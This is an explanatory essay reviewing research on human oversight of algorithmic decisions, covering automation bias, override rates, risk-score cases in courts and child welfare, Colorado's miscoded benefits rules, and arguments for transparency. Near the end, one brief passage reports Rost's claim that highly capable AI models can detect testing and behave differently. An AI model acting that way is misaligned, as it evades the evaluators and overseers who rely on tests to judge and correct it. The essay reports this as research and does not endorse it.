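A useful count would also include decisions made by people, because a million automatic refusals is hard to interpret without the total number of applications. It would need to show how often staff overrode the software too, since some may approve every recommendation without reading it.

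## When a person approves the computer's output, who is deciding?

A person who approves a computer's output is deciding the case only if their own judgement could have changed the outcome. The Dutch grants officials of the early 1980s could reject what the computer proposed, but in practice they merely pressed a button. A doctor who treats a risk score as one piece of evidence among several may be deciding as fully as she did without it. Most people who use such systems are somewhere in between. Ji (2026) points out in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that someone can remain responsible for the final decision while the system changes what they pay attention to and how confident they feel.

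When the computer is right, a careful reviewer and a careless one both approve its output. Many researchers have therefore focused on what people do when it is wrong.

### Why people follow the computer

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A doctor makes an error of commission if she orders an invasive test on the software's recommendation although the patient's notes show it is unnecessary. She makes an error of omission if she misses a tumour because the software did not flag it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) gives a prominent example of omission from aviation, where pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to rely on automatic cues instead of looking for problems themselves.

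According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, psychologists explain automation bias mainly as a problem of attention. Workload is one likely cause. A person with forty files to finish before lunch can easily save time by not checking recommendations that are usually right. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely on software more.

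Another likely cause is that staff presume the system is accurate. Organisations often buy a system because they expect it to predict better than their staff, so some trust is reasonable, but staff can easily trust it too much. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research on London police officers who used live facial recognition. The officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as the matches actually were.

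Staff may also follow the computer because overriding it is risky for them. If a loan officer approves an applicant whom the software rejected, and the applicant defaults, the bank has a record that the officer overrode the software. If the officer goes along with a mistaken rejection, nobody is likely to ask about it. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, interviewed judges in Virginia, many of whom described a similar imbalance. A judge suffers more for releasing someone who commits another crime than for locking up someone who would not have. A high risk score probably makes this worse because it leaves a written record that the judge was warned.

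De-Arteaga and colleagues note that accountability can also reduce automation bias. This is presumably true only if staff must answer for all their decisions, not just their overrides.

Some people make the opposite mistake and ignore a system's advice after seeing it go wrong, even when it is more accurate than they are. This is called algorithm aversion. Meyer cites a review which found that clinicians used decision support on average in only 34.2% of the events where they could have. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias has mostly concerned tasks such as diagnosis, where there is a right answer that a person could in principle find. Research on aversion has mostly concerned forecasts, often of how people will behave, where any forecaster will make mistakes, so findings about pilots are a weak guide to how judges will treat a system's advice.

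### Experiments with algorithmic advice

In experiments published between 2019 and 2021, Ben Green and Yiling Chen had people make predictions and simulated decisions with the help of risk scores. Green reports that participants were poor at judging how accurate a prediction was, and that when they departed from the algorithm, they were usually wrong to do so. They also used its advice in racially biased ways.

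A judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial has to weigh the risk of another crime against the harm of jailing someone no court has convicted. Green and Chen also found that people who saw a risk score in simulated decisions gave more weight to risk without realising it. Someone could therefore reject many of the software's recommendations and still decide differently than she would have without them.

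Asking staff how much freedom they have might not reveal such a change. De Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, surveyed 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority. Inspectors who worked with more automation felt that they had less discretion. They also applied rules more strictly and took more account of the opinions of others, such as colleagues. But feeling that they had less discretion did not explain these differences.

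Automation bias does not appear in every experiment. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found no evidence of it, although Laux and Ruschemeier cite their work as an example of the bias in public administration. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it, and they were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

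In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow advice that predicted poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Even an unbiased algorithm could therefore lead to unequal outcomes if people accept its advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

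*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether people and software decide well together. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare experiments that scored performance differently, the paper uses Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

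People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23), and the gap was slightly larger in tasks where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). Meyer describes the same pattern as a fairly consistent finding in research on aided decisions.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a team that used the same experimental design for different tasks:

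| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the software. On average, showing an explanation or the software's level of confidence made no significant difference.

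More than 95% of these systems left the final decision to a person, an arrangement like the one many rules on human oversight require. But results varied greatly, and participants ranged from doctors to students and paid online workers, so the average result is a poor prediction for any particular office. Some newer research involves people with relevant training. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) is a field experiment in selective college admissions, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares automation bias and algorithm aversion among people at the United States Military Academy and the general public.

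### Counting overrides

Organisations often point to overrides as evidence that people are still in charge. Green found that developers and managers of risk assessment tools make this argument. He also found that British and European data protection authorities warn in their guidance that a decision may count as fully automated if the reviewer agrees with the software too often.

Consider an invented system that makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer overrides 30. In 15 of these cases the system was wrong, so she corrects an error. In the other 15 it was right, so she creates one. The total is now

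100 − 15 + 15 = 100.

The overrides show that she is using her own judgement, but they have not made the decisions any more accurate.

The reviewer does much better than chance. If she had picked 30 cases at random, about 3 would have been errors, and the total would have risen to 100 − 3 + 27 = 124. Her overrides hit errors five times as often, yet the total stays at 100. With yes-or-no decisions, overriding reduces the number of errors only if the system is wrong in more than half of the cases the reviewer picks. That threshold is harder to reach as the system improves. If it made only 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, she would have to hit errors 25 times as often as chance to keep the total from rising. Green makes the related argument that judging an accurate system's predictions is harder than making predictions oneself.

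In the hotel review experiment, the AI alone would make 270 errors in 1,000 reviews, and people using it would make 310. In the bird experiment, people using the AI would cut its errors from 270 to 100.

Even when a reviewer's overrides leave the total number of errors unchanged, they can change who is harmed, because the people whose cases she corrects are not the people whose cases she gets wrong. Some errors also matter more than others. If a wrongful refusal of emergency housing does far more damage than a wrongful approval, 30 overrides that replace wrongful refusals with wrongful approvals may be well worth making.

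### Judges in Virginia and Kentucky

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s. When someone convicted of a nonviolent felony scored below a cut-off, the judge received a recommendation to divert them from jail or prison but could ignore it. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, who should be very similar apart from the recommendation. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendations therefore influenced judges, but judges still diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

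Much of this disagreement concerned young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young people tended to get high risk scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Using the scores raised young defendants' probability of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. On the question of youth, at least, the judges were plainly deciding for themselves. Anyone who wanted only to predict crime would count many of these overrides as errors, but a judge who thinks young people are less to blame would not, so a tally of errors like the one above is useful only if people agree on what an error is.

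The tool did not bring the benefits its supporters expected. Overall incarceration for nonviolent offenders stayed the same, there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, incarceration would have fallen but sentences for young people would have increased.

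Virginia's separate tool for sex offences could recommend only longer sentences, and only for people with high scores. Sentences nevertheless fell overall after it was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political attack if someone they had treated leniently reoffended. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits what judges told them about blame.

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the nonviolent tool changed racial disparities across the state. But in the courts that responded to it most, sentences for black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants. This was partly because black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with the same high scores.

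*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Alex Albright's 2019 working paper on bail in Kentucky, describes a similar problem, according to a summary by De-Arteaga and colleagues. The racial gap in incarceration grew after judges began using risk scores. Judges in counties with a larger white population followed the tool more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. Overriding a low score usually means treating the defendant more harshly than the tool recommends, so black defendants benefited less from good scores. A statewide average override rate would not have shown these differences.

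### A child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania

People have caught a computer's mistakes in practice. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. The county labelled the riskiest cases as mandatory to investigate, but workers could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

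A technical fault then gave the model incorrect data, such as zeros for some families that had a history with public services, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. No one could ethically have set this up as an experiment with real children. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had done up to December 2017.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label and 57% of those given it by mistake. The difference is fairly modest. Workers weren't necessarily wrong to investigate the 57%, since a case could need investigating without belonging in the highest category.

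Call workers did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they selected almost 60% of those that should have scored higher for investigation, and about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the selected families and accepted more than half of the under-scored cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the call workers had noticed real signs of risk.

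The call workers investigated about 45% of cases both before and after the tool arrived, but afterward they chose more of the high-scoring ones, so they had not simply ignored it. The share of investigations that led to no services and involved no existing case fell from 63% to 56%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think that working conditions helped, although they could not test this with past data. The workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the county's own records, which were correct even when the model's inputs were not. They had also learned the job without a score. New workers who have always had one might be less likely to notice when it is wrong. The tool gave no reasons for its scores, and the researchers suggest that a neat summary of the data might have discouraged workers from checking the original records.

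### When rules require a human reviewer

Green's influential article criticises the idea that a human reviewer makes an algorithm safe to use. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by computer, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" oversight. He argues that most evidence shows people cannot reliably do what these policies require. He writes that the policies can therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can promise human review instead of fixing or abandoning a bad algorithm.

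Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use the scores if they can't change any sentences, and that if they can, the court should have examined the tool more closely.

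Rules that cover only "solely" automated decisions also encourage organisations to add a person who does very little. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scores. The added person may then take the blame when something goes wrong. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and the department disciplined the detective, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but Green holds the people who chose the system more responsible.

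Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. The Allegheny workers corrected some serious errors, and in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, people improved on the AI when they were better at the task than it was. But agencies often adopt algorithms because they expect better predictions than their staff make, and in those cases the experiments support his pessimism.

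He also accepts that some changes can help, such as asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. A loan officer could read the file, record a provisional answer and only then open the score. If the two disagreed, she would know to look at the case again. The bank could also learn how often she changed her mind, and whether her first answer or the score had been better. However, the bank would lose much of the time it hoped to save, since someone would have to read every file properly.

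Reviewers need authority as well as time, and both depend on their employer. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that employers should share this duty, because suppliers design the screen but employers control the workload. They also argue that a warning about bias is not enough if it does not change how people work. Enforcement would be difficult, because one bad decision rarely proves automation bias. Experts might have to examine records, such as time stamps showing how long a reviewer spent on each case.

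Green would still object that good reviewers cannot make an unjust system acceptable and might make it harder to oppose. He wants agencies to publicly justify their need for an algorithm, and to show that people can oversee it, before they adopt it. An agency could start by giving staff past cases with known outcomes, some with the software's recommendations and some without, and comparing the staff's errors with those of the software alone.

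## Why does removing the human decision maker make transparency more important?

People have always wanted reasons for decisions that affect them, whoever makes those decisions. The argument that automation makes this need more pressing usually has four steps:

1. After automation, nobody who considered the case is left to give reasons for the decision.
2. Designers take over the discretion that caseworkers used to have, and their choices apply to every case.
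3. Program code makes general rules and decides individual cases at the same time, so it escapes the legal safeguards for both.
4. One mistake repeats across thousands of cases, and no caseworker is there to notice it.

These steps call for different kinds of information. An applicant who has nobody to ask needs to know why she was refused, while the risk that the system will repeat a mistake is a reason to let outsiders test all of it.

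### Someone to ask

An applicant refused by an official can ask that official why. The answer may be poor, but a supervisor or a court can question it, and the official may realise while giving it that the decision was wrong. The Dutch officials who awarded a girl a smaller grant because she could sew her own clothes had a bad reason, but she could have objected to it if one of them had admitted it.

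*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns et al., 2018) argues that information about how a decision was made helps to justify it, and that automated systems in their basic form do not provide this information. Such systems provide reasons only if someone designs them to.

Colorado's benefits system gave little information about how it reached decisions. The state introduced it in September 2004 to handle Medicaid, welfare payments and food stamps. According to Citron, it displayed only the words "Eligibility Denied", without showing whether the reason was income, living arrangements or family relationships. One family received 71 conflicting notices about Medicaid in six months. Staff could not reconstruct decisions either, because the system kept no audit trail, which is a record of the facts and rules behind each result. Its designers could have included one but chose not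 to. Similarly, Citron and Calo report that Arkansas officials admitted in federal court that they did not know how their algorithm for allocating home care to disabled people worked.

In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale (2019) argues that automation merely shifts responsibility from judges and regulators to the people who write the code, and that particular people should have to explain what an algorithm decides. He describes a fine that a red-light camera imposes and a computer takes from the driver's bank account, with no possibility of appeal. Under his proposal, the driver could ask someone to explain the fine, but that person, like the people who write a loan formula, could defend only the general rule. This may be enough for small matters, and Pasquale himself is happy for a chatbot to issue fishing licences.

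### Designers' discretion

Bovens and Zouridis found that system designers became the central staff of highly automated agencies. Citron explains that programming gives them so much influence because programmers have to interpret a policy to code it, often without knowing much about the policy area. They also tend to prefer yes-or-no questions, which are easy to code, whereas many policies require an official to weigh several factors together.

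Her example is a federal rule that limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps. The rule has six exceptions, which refer to other exceptions, which refer to still more. Citron writes that a programmer "may be tempted" to code the three-month limit and leave the exceptions out. She does not report that anyone did so, but the difference would be easy to miss in a long program. The simplified rule is

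stop payments if months received ≥ 3

and the correct one is

stop payments if months received ≥ 3 and no exception applies.

Suppose 10,000 people reach the limit and the exceptions protect 1,500 of them. An automated system that applies the simplified rule, without the exceptions, cuts off all 1,500. A caseworker could make the same simplification, but she would apply it only to her own claimants.

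Designers also make choices that do not look like rules. For two years, Colorado's website told people who needed emergency help with their benefits to call a number with a recorded menu of nine options, none of which covered food stamps or Medicaid. Citron suggests that the menu amounted to a decision to deny these people emergency help, although federal law requires it for food stamps. Technical staff can also influence a policy before anyone writes code for it. A legal services worker told Citron's audience at a Harvard event that information technology specialists in Massachusetts had talked officials out of benefits policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate.

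Moving discretion from caseworkers to designers can make transparency easier. No one could publish the habits of several hundred caseworkers, but a designer's choices are in one place, and a person who reads them learns something about every case. In practice, private vendors usually built the American systems and kept the code secret. Publishing it would not have been enough, since a systems analyst told Citron that Colorado's code would be slow and expensive to decipher. Claimants and their lawyers would probably have learned more from a plain-language list of the rules the program applied, which they could have compared with the law.

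### Rules and individual cases

Citron's main legal argument starts from a distinction in American law. When an agency decides a case in which a particular person could lose something important, the Constitution generally requires notice of the reasons and a chance to be heard. When an agency makes a rule for many people, it cannot hear them all, so it usually has to publish the proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in two Denver tax cases. In 1908 it ruled that property owners were entitled to a hearing because they faced a special tax based on their own circumstances, and in 1915 it ruled that no hearing was required for a tax increase that applied to everyone.

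When a programmer wrongly codes a rule in software that decides individual benefits cases, the programmer has in effect made a new rule. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's system. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law. Some mistakes favoured applicants, such as one that let college students have food stamps even if they worked less than the twenty hours a week federal law required. Nobody had a chance to comment on these rules, because the state did not know it was making them.

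Citron imagines a 60-year-old woman in Colorado who has lost her apartment, stayed with her sister for two weeks and now lives on the streets. She is homeless under federal law, which can entitle her to more food stamps. A worker enters her details and also records whether she is a "beggar", which the computer program requires but no federal or state policy does. The program does not classify her as homeless, and the worker adopts the result.

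The woman has no way of finding out what went wrong. The worker may have described the stay with her sister incorrectly. A programmer may have excluded everyone who stays with relatives temporarily. The answer about begging may have counted against her. She needs a hearing if the worker got the facts wrong, but if a programmer changed the rule, she and everyone else affected should have been able to comment on it first. Until somebody tells her which of these happened, she cannot know which procedure the state owed her. She needs transparency to use rights she already has.

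A hearing might not help much. The hearing officer may assume that the computer is right, and the rules on impartiality cover personal and financial connections, not trust in software. The person challenging the decision could ask for an expert to explain the code, but before allowing extra procedures, courts weigh the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost to the government. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976).

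Citron objects that a court that applies the test to one claimant counts the whole cost of examining the program and only a tiny part of the benefit. Suppose that the expert costs $40,000, the claimant could lose $1,800, and there is a 10% chance that the expert finds a coding error that would win her the money. The expected benefit to her is

0.10 × $1,800 = $180,

so a court would refuse. If the same error would affect 5,000 claimants equally, the expected benefit of the same examination is 5,000 × $180 = $900,000. An extra hearing before a human official costs money again in every later case, but once programmers have corrected a rule, it costs almost nothing to apply the correction to everyone else.

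Code mostly escapes both sets of safeguards, but not entirely. Colorado residents brought a class action over delayed and wrongly reduced benefits, and the federal government sought more than $10 million from the state for overpaid food stamps. But these cases followed a failure so large that it was obvious. Citron points out that if the system had failed less badly, the state might never have found the invalid rules.

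### One mistake in thousands of cases

Automation doesn't necessarily produce more mistakes. Suppose that 100 caseworkers handle 100 cases each, that a certain rule matters in every case, and that each caseworker has a 5% chance of misreading it. On average, five of them misread it and get 500 of the 10,000 cases wrong. If one programmer codes the rule for all 10,000 cases and also has a 5% chance of misreading it, the average is the same:

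0.05 × 10,000 = 500.

The program's errors follow a very different pattern, though. Nineteen times out of twenty, it makes no errors of this kind, and the other time it gets every case wrong.

Errors in a program are harder to find by comparing cases than errors made by individual caseworkers. When five caseworkers read a rule differently from their 95 colleagues, two neighbours in the same situation may get different answers, and one of them will probably complain. A wrongly coded program gives both neighbours the same wrong answer. The consistency that supporters of automation promote is an advantage when the rule is right, but to find out that a rule is wrong, someone has to compare it with the law, which requires access to the rule.

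In Colorado, the error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the new system to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. Citron puts the total across all the programmes at hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. The state had tested the system in a few counties for only twenty days before using it statewide.

In Colorado, staff knew about many of the mistakes, contrary to the claim that no caseworker notices them. They entered fictitious data to get around them, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for such workarounds. But the people who noticed the mistakes could not change the program. A newspaper reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, and programmers did not correct the rule until March 2007. The fictitious data must also have made the files less reliable as records of what had happened in each case.

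A fully automated system has fewer people to notice errors, and they may notice some types more than others. Citron gives the example of the American no-fly list, which matches passengers' names against those of suspected terrorists. Officials will probably study and correct the algorithm if a terrorist gets onto a plane, but probably not if it picks out a four-year-old boy, as has happened. Correcting only one type of error makes the system steadily more biased towards the other.

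### Would a perfect system still owe people explanations?

On these arguments, transparency is a way to find mistakes, so we would need it less as systems made fewer of them. Some philosophers think much of the need would remain.

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, imagines a government that selects all its employees with an algorithm called GOV-1, which chooses better candidates than any group of people or any other program could. GOV-1 is fair, the public trusts it, the government answers for its mistakes, and rejected applicants can have a non-AI system review their applications. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who wants a government job can't tell whether to work for higher grades, spend a year abroad or stay on in the student union. She also can't judge whether the job is worth the sacrifices to her family life or friendships,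 because she doesn't know what it would take to get it.

Vaassen defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that she can't grasp what causes its results and how the results would change if those causes changed. It follows that she lacks knowledge of how to influence an opaque system. Neither better accuracy nor a right of appeal removes this problem. He adds that people are less responsible for results they had no reliable way to bring about, so it would be unfair to blame a student assessed by such a system for preparing badly.

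This gives people a claim to information before they apply as well as after a refusal. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) likewise treats knowledge of the criteria as the minimum a person needs to improve her chances, and adds that the criteria must stay fairly stable. If a lender publishes its criteria in March but changes them by retraining its model in April, the published criteria won't help applicants who spent that month trying to meet them.

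Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, makes a related case in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), but concentrates on institutions where some people have power over others, such as workplaces, schools and public agencies. People in a weak position there need to be able to protect their own interests, which requires knowing the rules well enough to plan around them and to show afterwards that someone broke them. Vredenburgh argues that an institution that withholds this information takes away people's ability to speak up for themselves, even if it treats them correctly.

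Both arguments concern the person affected by the decision. Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), focuses more on the rest of the community. He argues that power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that those who hold it are using it properly and have the authority to do so. Officials who cannot explain the computer systems they rely on fail this requirement, even if nobody has complained. On Lazar's account, a benefits agency could send each claimant a clear private letter and still fail, because the public could not judge the system as a whole.

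These arguments are persuasive about jobs, college places and other things people prepare for, but weaker when people cannot prepare. A sixty-year-old who learns that her age raised her insurance premium can predict her next premium but can do little about it. The arguments also apply to human decision makers, as Vaassen acknowledges. A hiring committee that kept its criteria secret would leave the student as badly off as GOV-1 does. Vaassen's argument therefore supports transparency in automated decisions, but not more transparency than human decision makers should provide.

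### Are people any more transparent?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) questions whether algorithms should have to meet a higher standard than people. It reviews evidence that much human decision-making also has serious transparency problems, and suggests that critics of algorithms overestimate how much people can reveal about their decisions. A judge can always give reasons, but she has no access to most of what went on in her brain and may put together a respectable account afterwards.

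Pasquale mentions a study in which the economists Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan found that judges gave young offenders longer sentences in the week after a prominent local college football team unexpectedly lost. No judge would give this as a reason in a judgment, and probably none of them knew about the effect. The offenders could ask the judge to explain the sentence, but the explanation would not have mentioned the football loss.

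Researchers could find this only by comparing many past sentences. An algorithm is much easier to investigate. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that investigators can give an algorithm as many cases as they like and see what happens when they change a single detail. If they submit the same application to a lender's program twice, changing only the applicant's sex, any difference in the score must come from that change. Nobody can do this reliably with a loan officer, who may remember the first application or guess the purpose of the test.

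This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a human decision is transparent because a human made it, but a weaker argument against demanding transparency from algorithms. Investigators can test a program only if someone lets them use it, and Kleinberg and colleagues themselves say the benefit depends on rules that require organisations to keep and share the necessary records. The contractor for Colorado's system could have run any number of test cases through it but did not test it for mistakes in the rules.

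If the same standard should apply to human and automated decisions, it would presumably be the kind of explanation people already give each other. A hiring committee can say that a candidate's references were weak without explaining what happened in its members' brains. An article on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, recommends keeping this standard when public agencies use AI. The agency would remain fully responsible for its decision and have to answer questions about it in ordinary language, even if no one could follow the mathematics.

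The danger is that an official who did not make the decision will write a plausible reason for it, which Zerilli and colleagues say people already do. Vaassen adds that an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals may not fit an algorithm, which arguably has neither, and can mislead even about people. If a committee is unconsciously biased against foreign-sounding names, applicants' names predict its choices better than the reasons its members believe they have. Vaassen therefore proposes that organisations report the differences between applicants that reliably change the result.

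Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, disagree more directly with Zerilli and colleagues. They argue that a double standard can be justified, and that in some situations algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people do. One reason is the number of cases a program decides. A loan officer who irrationally dislikes a certain postcode harms the applicants she handles, while the same bias in a program may harm applicants across the country. People also share a good deal of common sense, so we can take for granted many things about their decisions that somebody has to check in a program. A nurse, for example, would be unlikely to reduce an amputee's care because he had "no foot problems", as Citron and Calo report that the Arkansas system did.

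The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported in 2022 on researchers who think that people overestimate how well they understand human decision makers. The researchers warn that society may lose out if it demands more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people. The magazine replied that someone must first provide clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. That evidence is information about the system, so even this argument against explanations requires some transparency.

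The double standard is therefore easiest to defend for information about a system as a whole, such as its rules, error rates and results on test cases. Organisations can produce this information far more easily for a program than for a person, and each finding applies to many more decisions. It is harder to justify giving an applicant a fuller explanation when a computer refuses her than when an official does, since the refusal does her the same harm.

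### Bringing the person back

If the trouble comes from removing a person, the obvious remedy is a right to a human decision, and European data protection law contains a version of this right. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) finds that none of four possible grounds supports a general right to a human decision from the state: that people are more accurate overall, that those affected have an interest in taking part and giving their own reasons, that machines do not give individual consideration or reasoned judgments, and that automation has harmful wider effects, particularly on who holds power.

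Flint, Michigan, used a machine-learning tool that was very effective at finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave it up under pressure from residents and returned to human judgement, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* tells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who failed an automated background check for housing assistance. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person examined the evidence behind the result. It was this examination that helped Taylor, although the story is often read as a case for human decisions.

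Huq also thinks human and machine decisions differ less than they seem to, because people help design every system. The disagreement is about when people should be involved. He would keep machines away from moral judgements, and from matters such as job performance where there is no good measure to predict. For other decisions, he prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a well-calibrated model's predicted risks match the observed rates, so about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the outcome. The right Huq proposes is broader and includes due process, privacy and equality.

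Huq's alternative suits systems that make predictions. It would have helped people in Colorado less, because the program there applied legal rules and the rules were wrong. Although it replaces the human decision maker, it still depends on transparency, since a claimant could hardly enforce a right to a well-calibrated decision without records of what the system had predicted and what happened afterwards.

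### Full automation and influential advice

Having no one to ask about a decision is the only transparency concern that depends on full automation. Even then, the difference can be small, because a loan officer who sees only the score can't explain how it was reached.

The other three steps require only that people follow the system's advice. Colorado's system was officially advisory, since caseworkers issued the final decisions. But programmers still made the rules, and the same mistakes reached thousands of people. Citron concludes that the practical difference between such mixed systems and fully automated ones "should not be overstated". She attributes the problem mainly to automation bias, but the workarounds suggest that some staff did not trust the computer at all and had no proper way to overrule it.

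The more often advice determines the result, the more the argument applies to it. If a wrongly coded rule produces 10,000 bad recommendations, 9,000 people suffer when staff follow 90% of them, and 4,000 when staff follow 40%. Virginia's judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders whom their risk tool recommended for diversion, so a mistake in that tool would have done less damage than one in Colorado's. An organisation that claims its system only advises should therefore be able to say how often its staff depart from the advice.

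People can also overlook the computer's part in a decision when it only advises a caseworker. A claimant who receives an automatic refusal may suspect that a program produced it, but if a caseworker signed the letter, the claimant may never think to ask whether a program was involved.

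## What do AI researchers and social scientists each mean by transparency?

Someone who knows that a program was involved may still learn nothing by asking. Jani Turunen, a data scientist, applied to the Finnish bank Osuuspankki for a car loan, and the bank's automated first check turned him down. When he called customer service for an explanation, as the bank had told him to, the employee could only read out a scripted line, "the machine makes an overall assessment using data". In *We are all black boxes*, Rannisto and Turunen use this story to argue that transparency is a relation between people, in which someone has to justify a decision and others can dispute it.

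AI researchers and social scientists would both say that the bank lacked transparency, but they would usually look for different things. An AI researcher would want to know how the model got from Turunen's data to a refusal. A social scientist would be more likely to ask why the bank had given the decision to a model and why its employee could offer only a scripted answer.

### Three sources of opacity

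Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'* distinguishes three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of expertise and the complexity of models. The third arises because learned models work in a way that doesn't fit "human-scale reasoning", a phrase *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes from Burrell.

This mismatch gets worse as models grow. The invented lender's formula has two inputs, and anyone can see what each one does. Suppose instead that a model has 300 inputs and that the effect of any one may depend on any other. There are then

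300 × 299 ÷ 2 = 44,850

pairs to consider. An expert who spent one minute on each would need about 93 eight-hour days, and would still not have looked at combinations of three.

Each source needs a different remedy, and Turunen could not tell from the phone call which one he needed. If the bank was hiding a short formula, disclosing it would have been enough, since a data scientist could have read it. If the employee had the formula but didn't understand it, the bank would have needed to train its staff or write a plain-language version. If the bank's own developers couldn't follow the model, publishing it would have achieved little, and the bank would have needed a simpler model or a way to explain the results of its existing one.

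Researchers differ on which source of opacity is hardest to address. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) suggests that developers can address both lack of expertise and the complexity of models by building explanations into their systems, but that deliberate secrecy can be hard to solve. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, treats secrecy as the easy case. His example is COMPAS, the risk tool in the Loomis case, which any reviewer with statistical training could assess if its owner had to disclose it. These views are compatible, because disclosing a formula takes no research but does require someone who is willing to do it or has the power to compel it.

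Rost also argues that disclosure stops working for the most capable AI models, because they can detect when someone is testing them and behave differently. Full access to a model's internal numbers and training records does not solve this. He offers the wider pattern as a hypothesis because he rated six systems of oversight by himself.

If nobody can make a model understandable, an organisation can still control how people use it. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) gives the example of a model that helps radiologists find abnormalities in chest X-rays. Even its developers can't interpret its internal logic, so the hospital restricts its autonomous use and documents each diagnostic decision.

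### Making the model visible

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) is an influential account among AI researchers of what it means to understand a model. Lipton complained that papers kept calling models "interpretable" without saying what they meant. He distinguished transparency in a narrow sense, which means understanding how the model works, from explanations added afterwards, which convey something useful about a result without necessarily showing how the model produced it.

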